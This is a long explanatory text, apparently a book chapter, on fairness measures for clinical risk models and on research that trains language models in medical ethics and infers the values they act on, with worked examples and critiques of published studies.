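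score (patient in group X) = score (same patient in group Y)

Counterfactual fairness requires that group membership not itself cause a different decision. An auditor can change "female" to "male" in a record, but if the patient had been born male, her job, weight and medical history might also have been different. Deciding which of these to change requires a theory of how sex affects health, and no dataset can fully confirm that theory.

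Net benefit by group measures how much good the tool does for the people in each group, so error rates matter only through their effect on that benefit.

### Why the measures conflict

The central conflict follows from arithmetic. In a group of N patients, p is the share who have the disease, and PPV (positive predictive value) is the share of flagged patients who have it.

1. The tool flags N × p × sensitivity patients who are ill.
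2. For each of them it also flags (1 − PPV) / PPV healthy patients. With a PPV of 50%, that is one healthy patient for every ill one.
3. The group contains N × (1 − p) healthy patients. Dividing the number of healthy patients flagged by this total gives the false positive rate (FPR):

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × sensitivity

If PPV and sensitivity are the same in two groups but p differs, the false positive rates must differ as well. Suppose a tool has a sensitivity of 80% and a PPV of 50% in both of these groups:

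| | Group X | Group Y |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Ill | 200 (20%) | 100 (10%) |
| Ill and flagged | 160 | 80 |
| Healthy and flagged | 160 | 80 |
| False positive rate | 160/800 = 20% | 80/900 = 8.9% |
| Share of group flagged | 32% | 16% |
| Net benefit at a 20% threshold | 0.12 | 0.06 |

A healthy person in group X is more than twice as likely to face a needless follow-up as a healthy person in group Y. Yet the tool detects the same share of ill patients in both groups, and the same share of its flags are correct. The hospital could equalise the false positive rates by flagging another 100 healthy people in group Y, but this would help nobody and would cut group Y's PPV from 50% to 31%.

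Net benefit also differs, at (160 − 0.25 × 160) / 1,000 = 0.12 for group X and 0.06 for group Y. A perfect tool would score 0.20 and 0.10, so this one achieves 60% of the possible net benefit in each group. The scores differ because disease is half as common in group Y, so it would be a mistake to read the difference as bias against that group.

### What the impossibility results rule out

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) used this identity to explain a dispute about COMPAS, a score that US courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as White ones to have a high-risk rating. Defenders of the score replied that a high-risk rating meant the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both claims were correct. In the data, 51% of Black defendants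 and 39% of White defendants reoffended, so a score with equal predictive value had to have unequal error rates.

Her result shows that when prevalence differs between groups, a tool cannot have equal PPV, equal sensitivity and equal false positive rates unless it never raises a false alarm or never detects anyone who is ill. It can have two of the three, as in the example.

Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for scores, before anyone sets a threshold. They considered three conditions: calibration within groups, the same average score for ill patients in both groups, and the same average score for healthy patients in both groups. All three can hold only if the tool predicts perfectly or the groups have equal rates of disease. A short calculation shows why. Let a be the average score of ill patients and b the average score of healthy ones. In a calibrated group the average of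 all scores equals the share who are ill, so

p × a + (1 − p) × b = p, and therefore p/(1 − p) = b/(1 − a)

If a and b are the same in both groups, p must be the same too, unless prediction is perfect (a = 1 and b = 0). In the example, if ill patients have an average score of 50% in both groups, healthy patients must average 12.5% in group X and 5.6% in group Y.

Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a tool can come close to meeting all three conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the groups have nearly the same rate of disease. The theorem applies to any way of assigning risks, so a panel of doctors would face the same limit as the software.

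Despite these results, a hospital can have a calibrated score and still equalise sensitivity by using a different threshold for each group. It can also shrink the conflict by improving the model. If the PPV in the example rose to 90%, the false positive rates would be 2.2% and 1.0%, a gap that few patients would notice. The theorems show that somebody has to choose which equality matters most, but they don't imply that helping one group must hurt another. The choice depends on what a flag leads to. In court a flag can bring a harsher penalty, so false positives are serious, whereas in medicine it usually brings help, so missed cases are often worse. *KAISEN* (2026), which presents an auditing method for clinical risk models and tries it on simulated data, therefore prioritises equal rates of missed cases for readmission and sepsis tools, with the number of sepsis alarms fixed.

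### How equality can make care worse

Suppose a cancer screening tool finds 80 of every 100 cancers in one group and 60 of every 100 in another. A developer could equalise sensitivity at 70, finding ten more cancers per 100 in the second group and missing ten more per 100 in the first. Or the developer could raise the second group to 70 and leave the first at 80, which would find more cancers overall but violate a rule of equal sensitivity.

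Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call the loss in the first group levelling down and explain why software tends to produce it. Developers usually look for the most accurate model that meets the equality rule. Relabelling the patients with the least certain predictions changes a group's sensitivity with the smallest loss of accuracy, because many of those labels were wrong anyway. Relabelling a few of these patients in both groups closes the gap with little loss of accuracy. Raising the worse-served group's sensitivity to 80 would mean relabelling patients whose predictions are fairly certain, which would reduce accuracy further.

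In standard examples from two popular toolkits, Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360, run on data about incomes and credit, the software improved results for the disadvantaged group and worsened them for the advantaged one. In a study of image recognition, most fairness methods reduced average sensitivity for every group. Developers can easily overlook such losses because they often report only the gap between groups, and a gap of zero could mean that a tool finds 80% of cancers in each group or 10% in each.

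Mittelstadt and colleagues object to a loss for the better-served group only when that loss does not cause the other group's gain. If a hospital has 100 scans to give out and moves ten of them from one group to another, the first group's loss makes the second group's benefit possible. People can defend this redistribution by appealing to need or to the priority of the worse off. Missing cancers in one group so that two percentages match is much harder to defend. Some egalitarians might value equal treatment for the sake of social solidarity, but a patient whose cancer the tool would otherwise have found could hardly accept that as a reason.

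Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum rates instead. A developer might require a sensitivity of at least 70% in every group, and the tool could pass without making any group worse off. Raising a group's sensitivity to the minimum causes more false alarms in that group, though, and someone still has to decide how many are tolerable.

### Reweighting the data

The simplest way to close a gap is to reweight the training records. If a group makes up 15% of a hospital's patients but only 5% of its records, the developer counts each of that group's records three times. Patterns in that group then have more influence on the model. However, a few unusual patients can also have a large influence, and the model may fit everyone else less well. The AI Fairness 360 example used this method, which can level down.

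Mateedulsatit and Srisa-An (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating AI Bias in Health Care*, tested it on the prediction of readmission within 30 days. They trained an ordinary model and a second that weighted records by race and used information about which data were missing. Neither model used race as an input. They tested the models on 20,203 hospital stays by patients with diabetes, then trained and tested both versions again on synthetic insurance claims.

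| | Hospital stays, ordinary model | Hospital stays, weighted model | Synthetic claims, ordinary model | Synthetic claims, weighted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest gap between racial groups in share flagged | 0.206 | 0.124 | 0.693 | 0.730 |
| Lowest group sensitivity divided by highest | 0.444 | 0.291 | 0.656 | 0.625 |
| AUC | 0.648 | 0.640 | 0.798 | 0.796 |
| Brier score | 0.231 | 0.213 | 0.187 | 0.183 |

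AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who returned than to a randomly chosen patient who did not. The Brier score is the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, so lower is better.

On the hospital stays, the weighted model moved closer to demographic parity but further from equal sensitivity. The lowest group's sensitivity fell from 44% of the best group's rate to 29%. The model also became slightly worse at ranking patients. On the claims data, the gap between groups in the share flagged grew. The estimates for small groups were imprecise, and the design cannot separate the effect of the weights from that of the missing-data features. Still, the results do not support the idea that reweighting reliably makes a model fairer.

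Although the Brier score improved, both models scored far worse than a model that gave every patient a risk of 11%. That model would have scored 0.099, because about 11% of the patients in the hospital data returned. Both models probably scored worse because training gave readmissions as much total weight as the far more common stays without one, which pushes predicted risks up. The weighted model was also poorly calibrated within racial groups, with calibration slopes, which should be 1, ranging from 1.48 to 3.90.

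### Adding constraints to training

A developer can instead leave the records unchanged and train the model to make as few errors as possible while keeping the gap between groups below a limit. This gives direct control over the chosen measure, but the model may meet the limit in any way, including by levelling down, which means performing worse for the group it served better.

Anderson and Visweswaran (2025), in *The Effect of Enforcing Fairness on Reshaping Explanations in Machine Learning Models*, imposed equalised odds between Black and other patients on four types of model. In data on urinary tract infections in young children, the gaps fell from 0.29–0.54 to 0.03–0.16. But a neural network became nearly equal by missing almost every infected child, whatever the child's race, and the share of infections it found fell from 53% to 1.5%. A random forest's sensitivity fell from 68% to 57%.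 The sensitivity of a simpler logistic regression rose from 49% to 52%, but it produced many more false alarms.

In a second medical dataset, on serious bleeding in people taking anticoagulants, the same constraint did almost no damage. The gaps between groups were already small, at most 0.08, and three of the four models were almost perfect, which is one of the cases in which the theorems allow every kind of equality. The infection data are closer to ordinary medicine, with a modest number of patients and imperfect predictions. In the test on those data, however, children were flagged at a predicted risk of 50%, whereas the clinical calculator developed from the same data recommends a urine sample at 2%. The constraint might do less damage at a threshold that clinicians would use.

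Adding the fairness constraint could also substantially reorder the inputs that mattered most to a model's predictions, sometimes differently for Black patients than for others. A doctor who had learned why the old model flagged children might find that those reasons no longer applied to the new one.

Larger studies have found similar results. In Stanford HAI's *Promoting Algorithmic Fairness in Clinical Risk Prediction* (2022), Stephen Pfohl and two colleagues summarised one that used three large datasets to predict deaths in hospital, long stays and readmissions. They found that minimising differences between groups lowered performance on several measures. Their conclusion that no technical solution can address unfairness without reducing accuracy is too strong, since the bleeding models lost almost no accuracy, and better data can improve a model for the group it serves worst.

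### Separate thresholds

Setting a separate threshold for each group changes the point at which the hospital acts without changing the model. This takes little effort and is easy to reverse, and anyone can see what has changed. A hospital can level up by lowering the threshold for the group whose cases it misses, or level down by raising the threshold for the other group.

The method requires the hospital to know each patient's group and to treat people with the same score differently because of it, which many people will consider discrimination. Whether it helps patients depends on how well the score is calibrated. Suppose a hospital acts at a risk of 20%, so that w is 0.25, and lowers the threshold to 12% for group Y to find more of its cases. If the score is well calibrated, a patient in group Y with a score of 15% has an expected benefit of 0.15 − 0.25 × 0.85, or about −0.06, so the lower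 threshold harms that patient by the hospital's own weighting. But if the score underestimates risk in group Y, and patients there who score 15% have a risk of 22%, the lower threshold corrects the error and gives them a positive expected benefit.

Pfohl, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness*, compared this approach with changing the training objective. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) quotes their finding that fairness objectives in training "typically do not improve model performance or confer greater net benefit", and reports that they favour training the model normally and then adjusting the thresholds. This advice is sound where the recorded outcome is equally accurate in every group and the hospital can choose its thresholds freely, but less useful where the records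 are biased or capacity limits how many people the hospital can treat.

### Training for the worst-off group

Ordinary training minimises the average error over all patients, so a large group counts for more than a small one. A developer can instead minimise the error for the group where it is highest. This applies the idea that the worst off should have priority, but "worst off" here means only having the least accurate predictions, and a group with more accurate predictions may be much sicker.

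Lowering a group's results does not in itself count as an improvement under this method, so it is safer in principle than a rule of equality. But it gives the other groups little protection, because a model would count as an improvement if it raised the lowest sensitivity from 60% to 61% and cut another group's from 90% to 62%. Matos and colleagues warn that measures of the worst group can have this effect, and that one very small group with unstable results can dominate them. The training methods that Pfohl and colleagues advised against included penalties on the worst group's performance, so the available evidence gives little reason to expect much from this approach in practice.

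If a model predicts badly for a group of patients because it was trained on few of their records, or because a device measures them less accurately, changing the training objective cannot supply the missing information. Better data could supply it without making predictions worse for other groups.

### What researchers check in practice

Liu, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *A scoping review and evidence gap analysis of clinical AI fairness*, examined 467 studies, all of which used retrospective data. Group fairness measures appeared in 93.1% of the studies and individual fairness in 4.3%. Only 14 papers considered whether calibration was equal across groups, although doctors rely on calibration when they read a model's output as a percentage. Clinicians took part in 33 of the studies.

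Of the 267 studies that tried to reduce bias, 65.9% changed how the model trained, 36.0% changed the data and 11.6% adjusted the model's output afterwards, usually through thresholds. Some used more than one method. Researchers have therefore used the approach that did poorly in Pfohl's comparisons far more often than the one that did better. One explanation may be that computer scientists can publish a paper on a new training method but not on a new threshold.

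Matos and colleagues found 63 different fairness metrics in 42 papers. Only 19 of the metrics were designed for health care, and only one measured clinical benefit. They call equalised odds "inadvisable despite being widely used", because it merges two kinds of error that have different consequences for patients. This is a good reason to report sensitivity and the false positive rate separately, but it doesn't settle whether both should be equal across groups. Matos and colleagues recommend comparing AUC and calibration between groups, and also net benefit where there is a clear clinical rationale. Like Mittelstadt and colleagues, they favour a minimum acceptable performance for every group over equality regardless of the consequences.

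They also complain that researchers rarely report how uncertain their results are. If a group contains 20 ill patients and the tool finds 16, its sensitivity is 80%, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%. Researchers may therefore mistake many chance differences for real gaps between groups and miss many real ones. They should also check combinations of characteristics, since a tool may work on average for women and for Black patients but fail older Black women, but these combined groups are smaller, so their results are even less certain. *Beyond Demographic Balance* (2026), a study of models that predict deaths in hospital, found that results for single characteristics can hide different patterns of error in combined groups. It also found that the same attempt to rebalance the data could look better or worse depending on whether it was judged by accuracy, sensitivity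 or false positive rate.

Outside this specialist literature, developers may not check their models for fairness at all. *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* covers 45 prominent articles on models for cardiovascular disease and COVID-19, none of which evaluated a fairness metric.

### Equal errors or benefit to each group

One argument for judging a tool by its benefit is that patients want to avoid diabetes or have a cancer found early, and have no separate interest in whether their group's false positive rate matches another's. Groups with equal error rates can also have very unequal results if a missed case does more damage in one group or treatment works less well there.

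A calculator for urinary tract infections shows that a model's errors can become more equal across groups with little change in the expected benefit to patients. Its first version used race to estimate a child's risk, and a later version replaced race with the child's history of infection and how long the fever had lasted. In *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models*, Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) found that the later version came significantly closer to equal sensitivity for Black and other children. They then modelled the consequences of each recommendation, including inserting a catheter to collect urine, giving antibiotics and leaving an infection untreated. The expected value of care, on a scale where higher is better, was 0.9504 with the old version and 0.9499 with the new one. The difference in expected value between the racial groups shrank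 from 0.015 to 0.007, but this could easily have been chance.

The revision changed many individual recommendations. Among 112 Black children, 27 newly qualified for a catheter and 7 no longer did. Among 180 other children, 8 newly qualified and 35 no longer did. Whether these changes matter depends on the value placed on them, which the study derived from what an insurer or a family might pay. A parent might give more weight to a painful procedure or a missed infection. The results show that equal sensitivity does not guarantee a fairer balance of benefits, but they are too imprecise to show that the revision made no difference.

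Ordinary net benefit has a flaw as a measure of fairness between groups. If a hospital treats nobody, every group has a net benefit of zero, although the group with more disease suffers more from the neglect. Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, correct this by including the disease burden that a group has to begin with:

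subgroup net benefit = 1 − p + λ × net benefit

Here λ is the share of the harm that treatment prevents when it reaches someone who needs it. In the earlier example, groups X and Y start at 0.80 and 0.90. If λ is 0.5, the tool raises them to 0.86 and 0.93. Group X has the higher ordinary net benefit but is still worse off. The tool narrows the gap from 0.10 to 0.07.

The researchers applied the measure to 477,558 people in UK Biobank, a large research database, using a model that would refer anyone with a 15% risk of diabetes to a lifestyle programme. Without a programme, White people scored 9,801 out of 10,000 and Asian people 9,380. A model that included ethnicity raised the Asian score by 55 points, the Black score by 25 and the White score by 7, so the groups with the most diabetes gained most. Leaving ethnicity out reduced the gain for Asian people by 32 points. The researchers also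 tried referring a random 5% of people, regardless of group. The needless referrals made both White and Asian people worse off but narrowed the gap between them by 25 points, so a narrower gap alone does not show an improvement.

When a hospital has enough capacity for everyone, it can use the best model for each group without any group gaining at another's expense. When capacity is scarce, one group's gain can be another's loss. In a second example, on lung cancer screening, Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues assumed that only 3% of people could have a scan. Moving from the policy with the greatest total benefit to the one best for the most deprived fifth of the population raised the benefit to that fifth by 4.2 points per 10,000 and lowered the benefit to the population as a whole by 0.8. Many people would accept that trade-off. Whether to accept it remains a judgment, but the calculation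 makes the gain and loss far clearer than a comparison of error rates would.

The measure uses a single disease to assess how badly off a group is, so a group with little diabetes but a lot of heart disease would seem better off than it is. Its weights are also averages, even though some patients dread a missed cancer far more than others do.

The most serious objection is that calculations of benefit inherit any bias in the recorded outcomes. Suppose illness is as common in group Y as in group X, at 200 cases per 1,000 people, but doctors have diagnosed only half of group Y's cases. Of the 160 people the tool flags in group Y, 80 have a recorded diagnosis and another 40 have the disease without one. The real net benefit is then (120 − 0.25 × 40) / 1,000 = 0.11, almost twice the recorded 0.06. The tool's real sensitivity is 120 out of 200, or 60%, though the records show 80%. Because doctors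 missed half of group Y's cases, the subgroup measure also starts the group at 0.90 instead of 0.80, which makes it look better off than it is.

This objection does not favour equal error rates, since they rely on the same records and go wrong in the same way. Predictive value and calibration also rely on those records, so the tool that predicted patients' costs could pass a calibration test and still overlook sicker Black patients. Matos and colleagues advise using measures such as demographic parity when the recorded outcomes may reflect unequal access to care. They suggest that such a measure might have revealed the cost tool's bias earlier, but a simple comparison of the shares flagged would not have. Black patients made up about 12% of the patients studied and 17.7% of those the tool selected for extra help, so it flagged them more often than White patients, though still too rarely given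 how ill they were. Demographic parity also cannot show whether a difference between groups comes from disease or from diagnosis, and a hospital that enforced it without knowing which could withhold care from a group that really is sicker. Telling the two apart requires a measure of illness that does not depend on who usually sees a doctor, such as test results from a random sample of people in each group.

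## Training language models on medical ethics and measuring the values they act on

Fairness measures compare a tool's output with what happened to patients, but many questions people ask a language model can't be checked this way. If someone with advanced cancer asks whether to have more chemotherapy, no later event will prove that "yes" was right, because the answer depends partly on how much the patient minds the side effects. A model that makes a recommendation weighs the possible benefit against those side effects, though nobody specified how it should. Developers can try to teach it medical ethics, and researchers can try to infer its values from its choices.

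### How values get into a language model

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a large body of text, which includes the opinions of doctors, insurers and patients. Developers then train it on people's ratings, usually by asking raters to pick the better of two answers to the same question. A second model learns to predict their picks, and the language model is trained further to produce answers that the second model scores highly. The raters may never discuss ethics, but the language model learns from their picks whether to urge treatment or lay out the options, and whether to mention cost. According to Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions—But For Whom?* (2025), Isaac Kohane considers this stage ethically more important than the biased data that critics have focused on.

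Developers can also write principles down. Anthropic has published a "constitution" that sets out what its Claude models should consider. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, quote passages from it on self-determination, protection from harm, individual wellbeing and equal treatment, which closely match the four principles of medical ethics. Like those principles, a list of considerations leaves open how much each one should count. Other developers train models directly on medical ethics, using laws, professional codes and worked cases.

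Finally, whoever deploys the model can add instructions that the patient never sees. In the growth hormone case, GPT-4 recommended treatment when told to answer as a paediatric endocrinologist and argued against it when told to answer as an insurer. Giving a model examples has less predictable effects. Kohane took 200 pairs of simulated patients, decided which patient in each pair should have priority, and compared his decisions with those of three models. When he showed the models some sample decisions, GPT-4 agreed with him more often and Claude less often. Claude also became less consistent with its earlier answers. A hospital that uses examples to convey its values to a model should therefore test whether they worked.

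### Training a model on Chinese medical ethics

The most complete attempt to train a model on medical ethics comes from China. Jin, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *A Human-Centric Pipeline for Aligning Large Language Models with Chinese Medical Ethics*, proceeded in five steps:

1. They chose 12 areas in which mistakes are serious, such as organ transplantation, assisted reproduction and end-of-life care. From 260 Chinese laws, clinical standards and ethical guidelines, they extracted 1,278 rules.
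2. They used a language model to turn the rules into questions phrased like those of real users. The resulting benchmark, MedES, has 4,004 open-ended ethical questions and 1,111 factual ones, plus 5,273 questions about emergency care and drug safety.
3. Six annotators graded answers from 12 models on six yes-or-no points. Two points concern risk: whether the answer is false or breaks a law or ethical norm, and whether it encourages something unsafe. The other four are whether it identifies the ethical issue, cites a norm, gives practical advice and shows empathy.
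4. The researchers trained an automatic evaluator on these grades. It agreed with the annotators on 97% to 100% of test answers, depending on the point.
5. A very large model, DeepSeek-R1, wrote several answers to each training question. The researchers kept only the answers to which the evaluator gave full marks, and used them to train a model about a hundredth of the size. They then generated more questions in the areas where the small model did badly, and repeated the process for five rounds.

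On the open-ended questions, a risky answer scores −1, and any other answer scores the share of the four quality points it earns.

| | Small model before training | Small model after five rounds | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky answers | 16.2% | 3.2% | 3.4% |
| Average score, open-ended ethics | 0.23 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| Correct, factual ethics | 26.8% | 43.1% | 60.2% |
| Correct, drug safety | 34.7% | 52.8% | 88.4% |
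| Correct, emergency care | 41.0% | 61.6% | 89.1% |

The small model scored higher on ethical advice than the large model that supplied its training material, but it still got more than half of the factual ethics questions wrong. Access to reference documents raised a small model's scores to 58.6% on factual ethics and 82.4% on drug safety.

The small model may have got its near-perfect ethics score partly by learning to give answers that Qwen models rate highly, because the evaluator that selected its training answers and the model that graded the test both belong to the Qwen family. The annotators, whom Jin and colleagues call experts, were undergraduates aged 18 to 20 with some training in medicine and ethics. The fall in risky answers is large enough that some of it is probably real, but experienced clinicians have not yet confirmed its size.

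Training a model on one country's norms can also make its advice wrong elsewhere. In one test case, a sperm donor had given a doctor photographs and family details because the doctor told him they would help couples choose. Before training, the small model advised him to store the data safely and talk to the couples. After training, it said that such information must stay confidential and suggested that he ask the hospital's ethics committee to investigate. The second answer is much better advice in China, where donor and recipients must remain anonymous to each other and the donor must remain anonymous to the child. In Britain, people conceived from sperm donated since 2005 can learn the donor's identity at 18, so a model trained on the Chinese rules could mislead a British donor.

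Jin and colleagues suggest that other countries could reuse the method with their own rules. That is plausible, though they tested only the Chinese version. The method would still treat the official rules as correct, which is a more basic limitation. It gives the model no practice in questioning a bad rule and little guidance where the law leaves the choice to the patient.

### Knowing the principles and applying them

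In *PRINCIPLISMQA*, Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested whether models that know medical ethics can also apply it. They wrote 2,182 multiple-choice questions based on textbooks and 1,466 open-ended questions based on case commentaries in the AMA Journal of Ethics. Each open-ended case has three to eight key points that a good answer should cover, and a language model gives full, half or no credit for each. An answer that covers two of four points fully and a third partly would score 2.5 out of 4, or 62.5%.

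Models that know about the same amount of medical ethics can differ greatly in how well they apply it. In tests by Hong and colleagues, Google's Gemma 3 27B scored 65.5% on knowledge and 40.1% on cases. MedGemma 27B, a medical version of Gemma, had almost the same knowledge score but scored 64.3% on cases. Hong and colleagues conclude that models know ethics but struggle to practise it. Many of the models they tested fit that description, but OpenAI's o3, the best overall, scored 74.4% on knowledge and 80.7% on cases, and two other strong models also did better on cases. The two percentages measure different things, so a gap between them means little, and comparing models on the same questions is more informative.

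Hong and colleagues also say that models have most trouble with beneficence, especially in practice, but in their results the trouble appears in the multiple-choice questions. o3 scored 82.4% on cases involving beneficence, slightly higher than on any other principle.

Even a perfect score on the cases would not show which principle a model puts first. If a patient at risk refuses to stay in hospital, an answer earns credit for discussing both the right to refuse and the duty to protect, and it can earn most of that credit whichever course it recommends. Learning a decision-maker's priorities requires looking at their choices, since a doctor could write an excellent essay on autonomy and then override every refusal.

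### How VALUEPRISM infers values from choices

Chandak and colleagues built VALUEPRISM, a set of 50 dilemmas, to measure the values that language models act on. Each dilemma has two recommendations that a reasonable physician could make. In one, a baby born at 25 weeks is on a ventilator with severe bleeding in the brain. Her parents want doctors to continue all life-sustaining treatment, and the physician must recommend either intensive care or comfort care. GPT-5.2 drafted the dilemmas from published cases. Physicians reviewed 110 drafts, rejected 60, and edited 24 of the 50 they kept.

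GPT-5.2 also labelled each option according to whether it promotes a value (+1), violates it (−1) or leaves it unaffected (0), and the reviewing physicians revised the labels in 18 of the 50 cases. Every case had to involve a trade-off, with neither option better in every respect. Twenty-five US physicians answered each case once. In January 2026, 12 models were instructed to act as an experienced physician and pick one option, and answered each case ten times. Neither these 25 physicians nor the models saw the value labels.

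The method then fits this equation to each decision-maker's choices:

logit(p) = w_A × d_A + w_B × d_B + w_N × d_N + w_J × d_J

Here p is the probability of choosing the first option, and logit(p) is the logarithm of the odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). The letters stand for autonomy, beneficence, nonmaleficence and justice. Each d is the first option's label minus the second's, so it runs from −2 to +2. Each w is the weight that best explains the choices across all 50 cases. A final step turns the four weights into shares that add up to 100%, the decision-maker's value profile:

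share of a value = e^(w / 0.262) / (sum of the same expression for all four values)

Chandak and colleagues chose the constant 0.262 because it best recovered the known profiles of simulated decision-makers.

In one dilemma, the choice is whether to hold a psychiatric patient involuntarily. According to the labels, a hold promotes beneficence and nonmaleficence and violates autonomy and justice. Suppose discharge does the opposite, so that the two options differ by +2 or −2 on every value. The published shares give each value's weight relative to justice as 0.262 × ln(value's share / justice's share). The physicians' weight on autonomy is 0.262 × ln(43.7 / 12.9) = 0.32. Setting justice's weight at zero does not affect the comparison between the options, because the four differences sum to zero.

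| | Difference (hold minus discharge) | Physicians' weight | Physicians' product | GPT-5.2's weight | GPT-5.2's product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | −2 | 0.32 | −0.64 | −0.22 | +0.44 |
| Beneficence | +2 | 0.21 | +0.42 | 0.41 | +0.82 |
| Nonmaleficence | +2 | 0.04 | +0.07 | −0.04 | −0.08 |
| Justice | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total, logit(p) | | | −0.15 | | +1.18 |

Converting the totals back into probabilities gives a 46% chance that a physician recommends the hold and a 76% chance that GPT-5.2 does. But GPT-5.2 usually gave the same answer all ten times instead of splitting its answers roughly 76 to 24. The equation therefore describes a tendency across many cases but poorly predicts what a model will recommend in a particular one.

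### Models and physicians compared

When asked about each case ten times, 11 of the 12 models gave the same answer every time in at least half of the cases. In 24 of the 50 cases, no more than 70% of the physicians chose the same option, but the models' answers varied no more in these cases than in the others. The comparison is slightly unfair, since one physician asked ten times might be just as consistent. But patients who all consulted one model would nearly all get the same advice, instead of the range they would get from 25 physicians.

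The models differed a good deal from one another. The table shows the pooled physicians and seven of the models:

| | Autonomy | Beneficence | Nonmaleficence | Justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians, pooled | 43.7% | 28.6% | 14.8% | 12.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.2% | 35.5% | 22.2% | 11.1% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 28.6% | 15.8% | 11.1% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20.5% | 21.8% | 52.6% | 5.1% |
| Sonar Pro | 12.8% | 16.1% | 32.0% | 39.1% |
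| Grok 4 | 8.1% | 43.1% | 8.5% | 40.3% |
| Kimi K2 | 6.9% | 58.5% | 16.9% | 17.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.1% | 67.6% | 12.1% | 14.2% |

Chandak and colleagues measured each profile's distance from the pooled physicians' profile. Eight models fell within the distance that included 95% of individual physicians. The other four, at the bottom of the table, gave autonomy 6.1% to 12.8% of the weight.

Most models fall within the physicians' range, but this offers limited reassurance because the range is based on distance, which doesn't show whether the models differ from physicians in the same direction. The weight individual physicians gave autonomy ranged from 16.7% to 81.3%. All 12 models gave it less weight than the pooled physicians did, and six gave it less than any physician on the panel. A patient who finds one doctor too paternalistic can look for another who defers more to patients, but switching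 between these models would help much less. Under a second statistical method, which shares information across decision-makers, four more models were probably outside the physicians' range.

The models would repeat the same recommendation almost every time, but their explanations give little indication of this. On average, the explanations mentioned 86% of the values at stake, counting both sides of the dilemma equally. Someone reading such a balanced answer might think the model could easily have recommended the opposite.

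All these profiles depend on the labels, which are a matter of judgment. When eight physicians labelled the cases again, pairs of them agreed on only 59% of labels. With the new labels, six of the 12 models kept the same top value, and only two kept the same order of all four values. The ranking of models by distance from the physicians was more stable, and GPT-5.2, Grok 4 and Sonar Pro remained the farthest away. The evidence that GPT-5.2's choices differ from the physicians' is therefore stronger than the evidence that it puts beneficence first.

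The physicians were unpaid volunteers, mostly from US academic medical centres, and another panel could have a different profile. The format also excludes much of what good doctors do with a dilemma, such as asking the patient more questions, consulting a colleague or finding a compromise. When the researchers dropped the instruction to choose, about 99% of answers still recommended one of the two options, but the models were still shown only those two. Profiles also go out of date. When the researchers tested GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, its weight on autonomy was 12.0%, about double that of GPT-5.2. Its weight on justice was 5.9%, down from 14.2% for GPT-5.2, and its usual recommendation had changed in six cases. GPT-5.6 Sol fell just inside the physicians' range.

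### When patients state their own values

A model's default values would matter less if it deferred to the patient's. In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, Basu (2026) gave four models a cancer case and a cardiology case with added statements of the patient's preferences, such as putting quality of life ahead of length of life. The models always acknowledged these values, but their ratings of how aggressive their own recommendations were, on a scale from 1 to 5, moved by an average of only 0.5 to 1.1 points, or 13% to 27% of the largest possible shift. (Basu's text gives 3% to 7%, apparently because it divides by the length of the scale twice.) When a preference implied more or less aggressive care, DeepSeek-R1's ratings always moved in that direction, and Gemini 3 Pro's did so 62.5% of the time.

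Requiring GPT-5.2 to list the patient's values before answering did not make its recommendations more responsive to them. Requiring it to score each treatment against those values helped a little, though the gain could have been chance. The test used only two cases, and a small shift may be correct if the medical facts leave little room for choice. But in VALUEPRISM, too, most answers stayed the same when the researchers reversed a value-laden statement, such as which treatment the patient preferred. Only 23% changed, compared with 3% when the researchers asked the same question again.

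### Choosing who gets a kidney

Models also differ from people when they choose between patients. Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, gave models from 2024 and 2025 the same choices between two kidney patients that earlier researchers had given people. When the patients differed in only one respect, the models mostly preferred younger patients and lighter drinkers, as most people did. They were less predictable when the patients differed in how many dependants they had. People favoured the patient with more dependants, while Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured the patient with fewer.

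The differences grew when considerations conflicted. People generally put age ahead of drinking, but might still choose a 70-year-old over a 30-year-old who drank heavily and had also had cancer. DeepSeek's models always chose the younger patient regardless of other factors, and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker. These models followed something like a strict ranking of considerations, in which lower ones can never outweigh a higher one. In cases designed to be controversial, most models often disagreed with the human majority. They gave more weight to the years a patient would gain, and less to time spent waiting, than people did.

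The models also rarely expressed indecision. In one experiment that included a coin flip among the choices, people used this option across most of the cases, but the models hardly ever did. Other wordings, such as "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information", made little difference. Dickerson and colleagues treat the coin flip as a sign of hesitation, but someone who agrees with Broome that equal claims deserve equal chances may choose a lottery on principle. A model that never chooses one has therefore in effect taken a position on lotteries.

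Training on human decisions made the models' choices more like people's. The researchers trained four open models on 3,960 choices by 132 people and tested them on other choices by the same people. The best model, Qwen 3 14B, matched 76.7% of the test choices, up from 58.0% before training and about the same as a simple decision tree. The trained models also began to choose to flip a coin, but more than 60% of their coin flips were in cases where the person had made a choice, and they missed over three-quarters of the cases where the person had flipped.

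Closer agreement with people is not always an improvement. After training, the models favoured lighter drinkers more often, as the participants had. If some participants were punishing patients for drinking, the models learned that too. A value inside a model is also harder to find and remove than a weight in a published score.

### A label for a model's values

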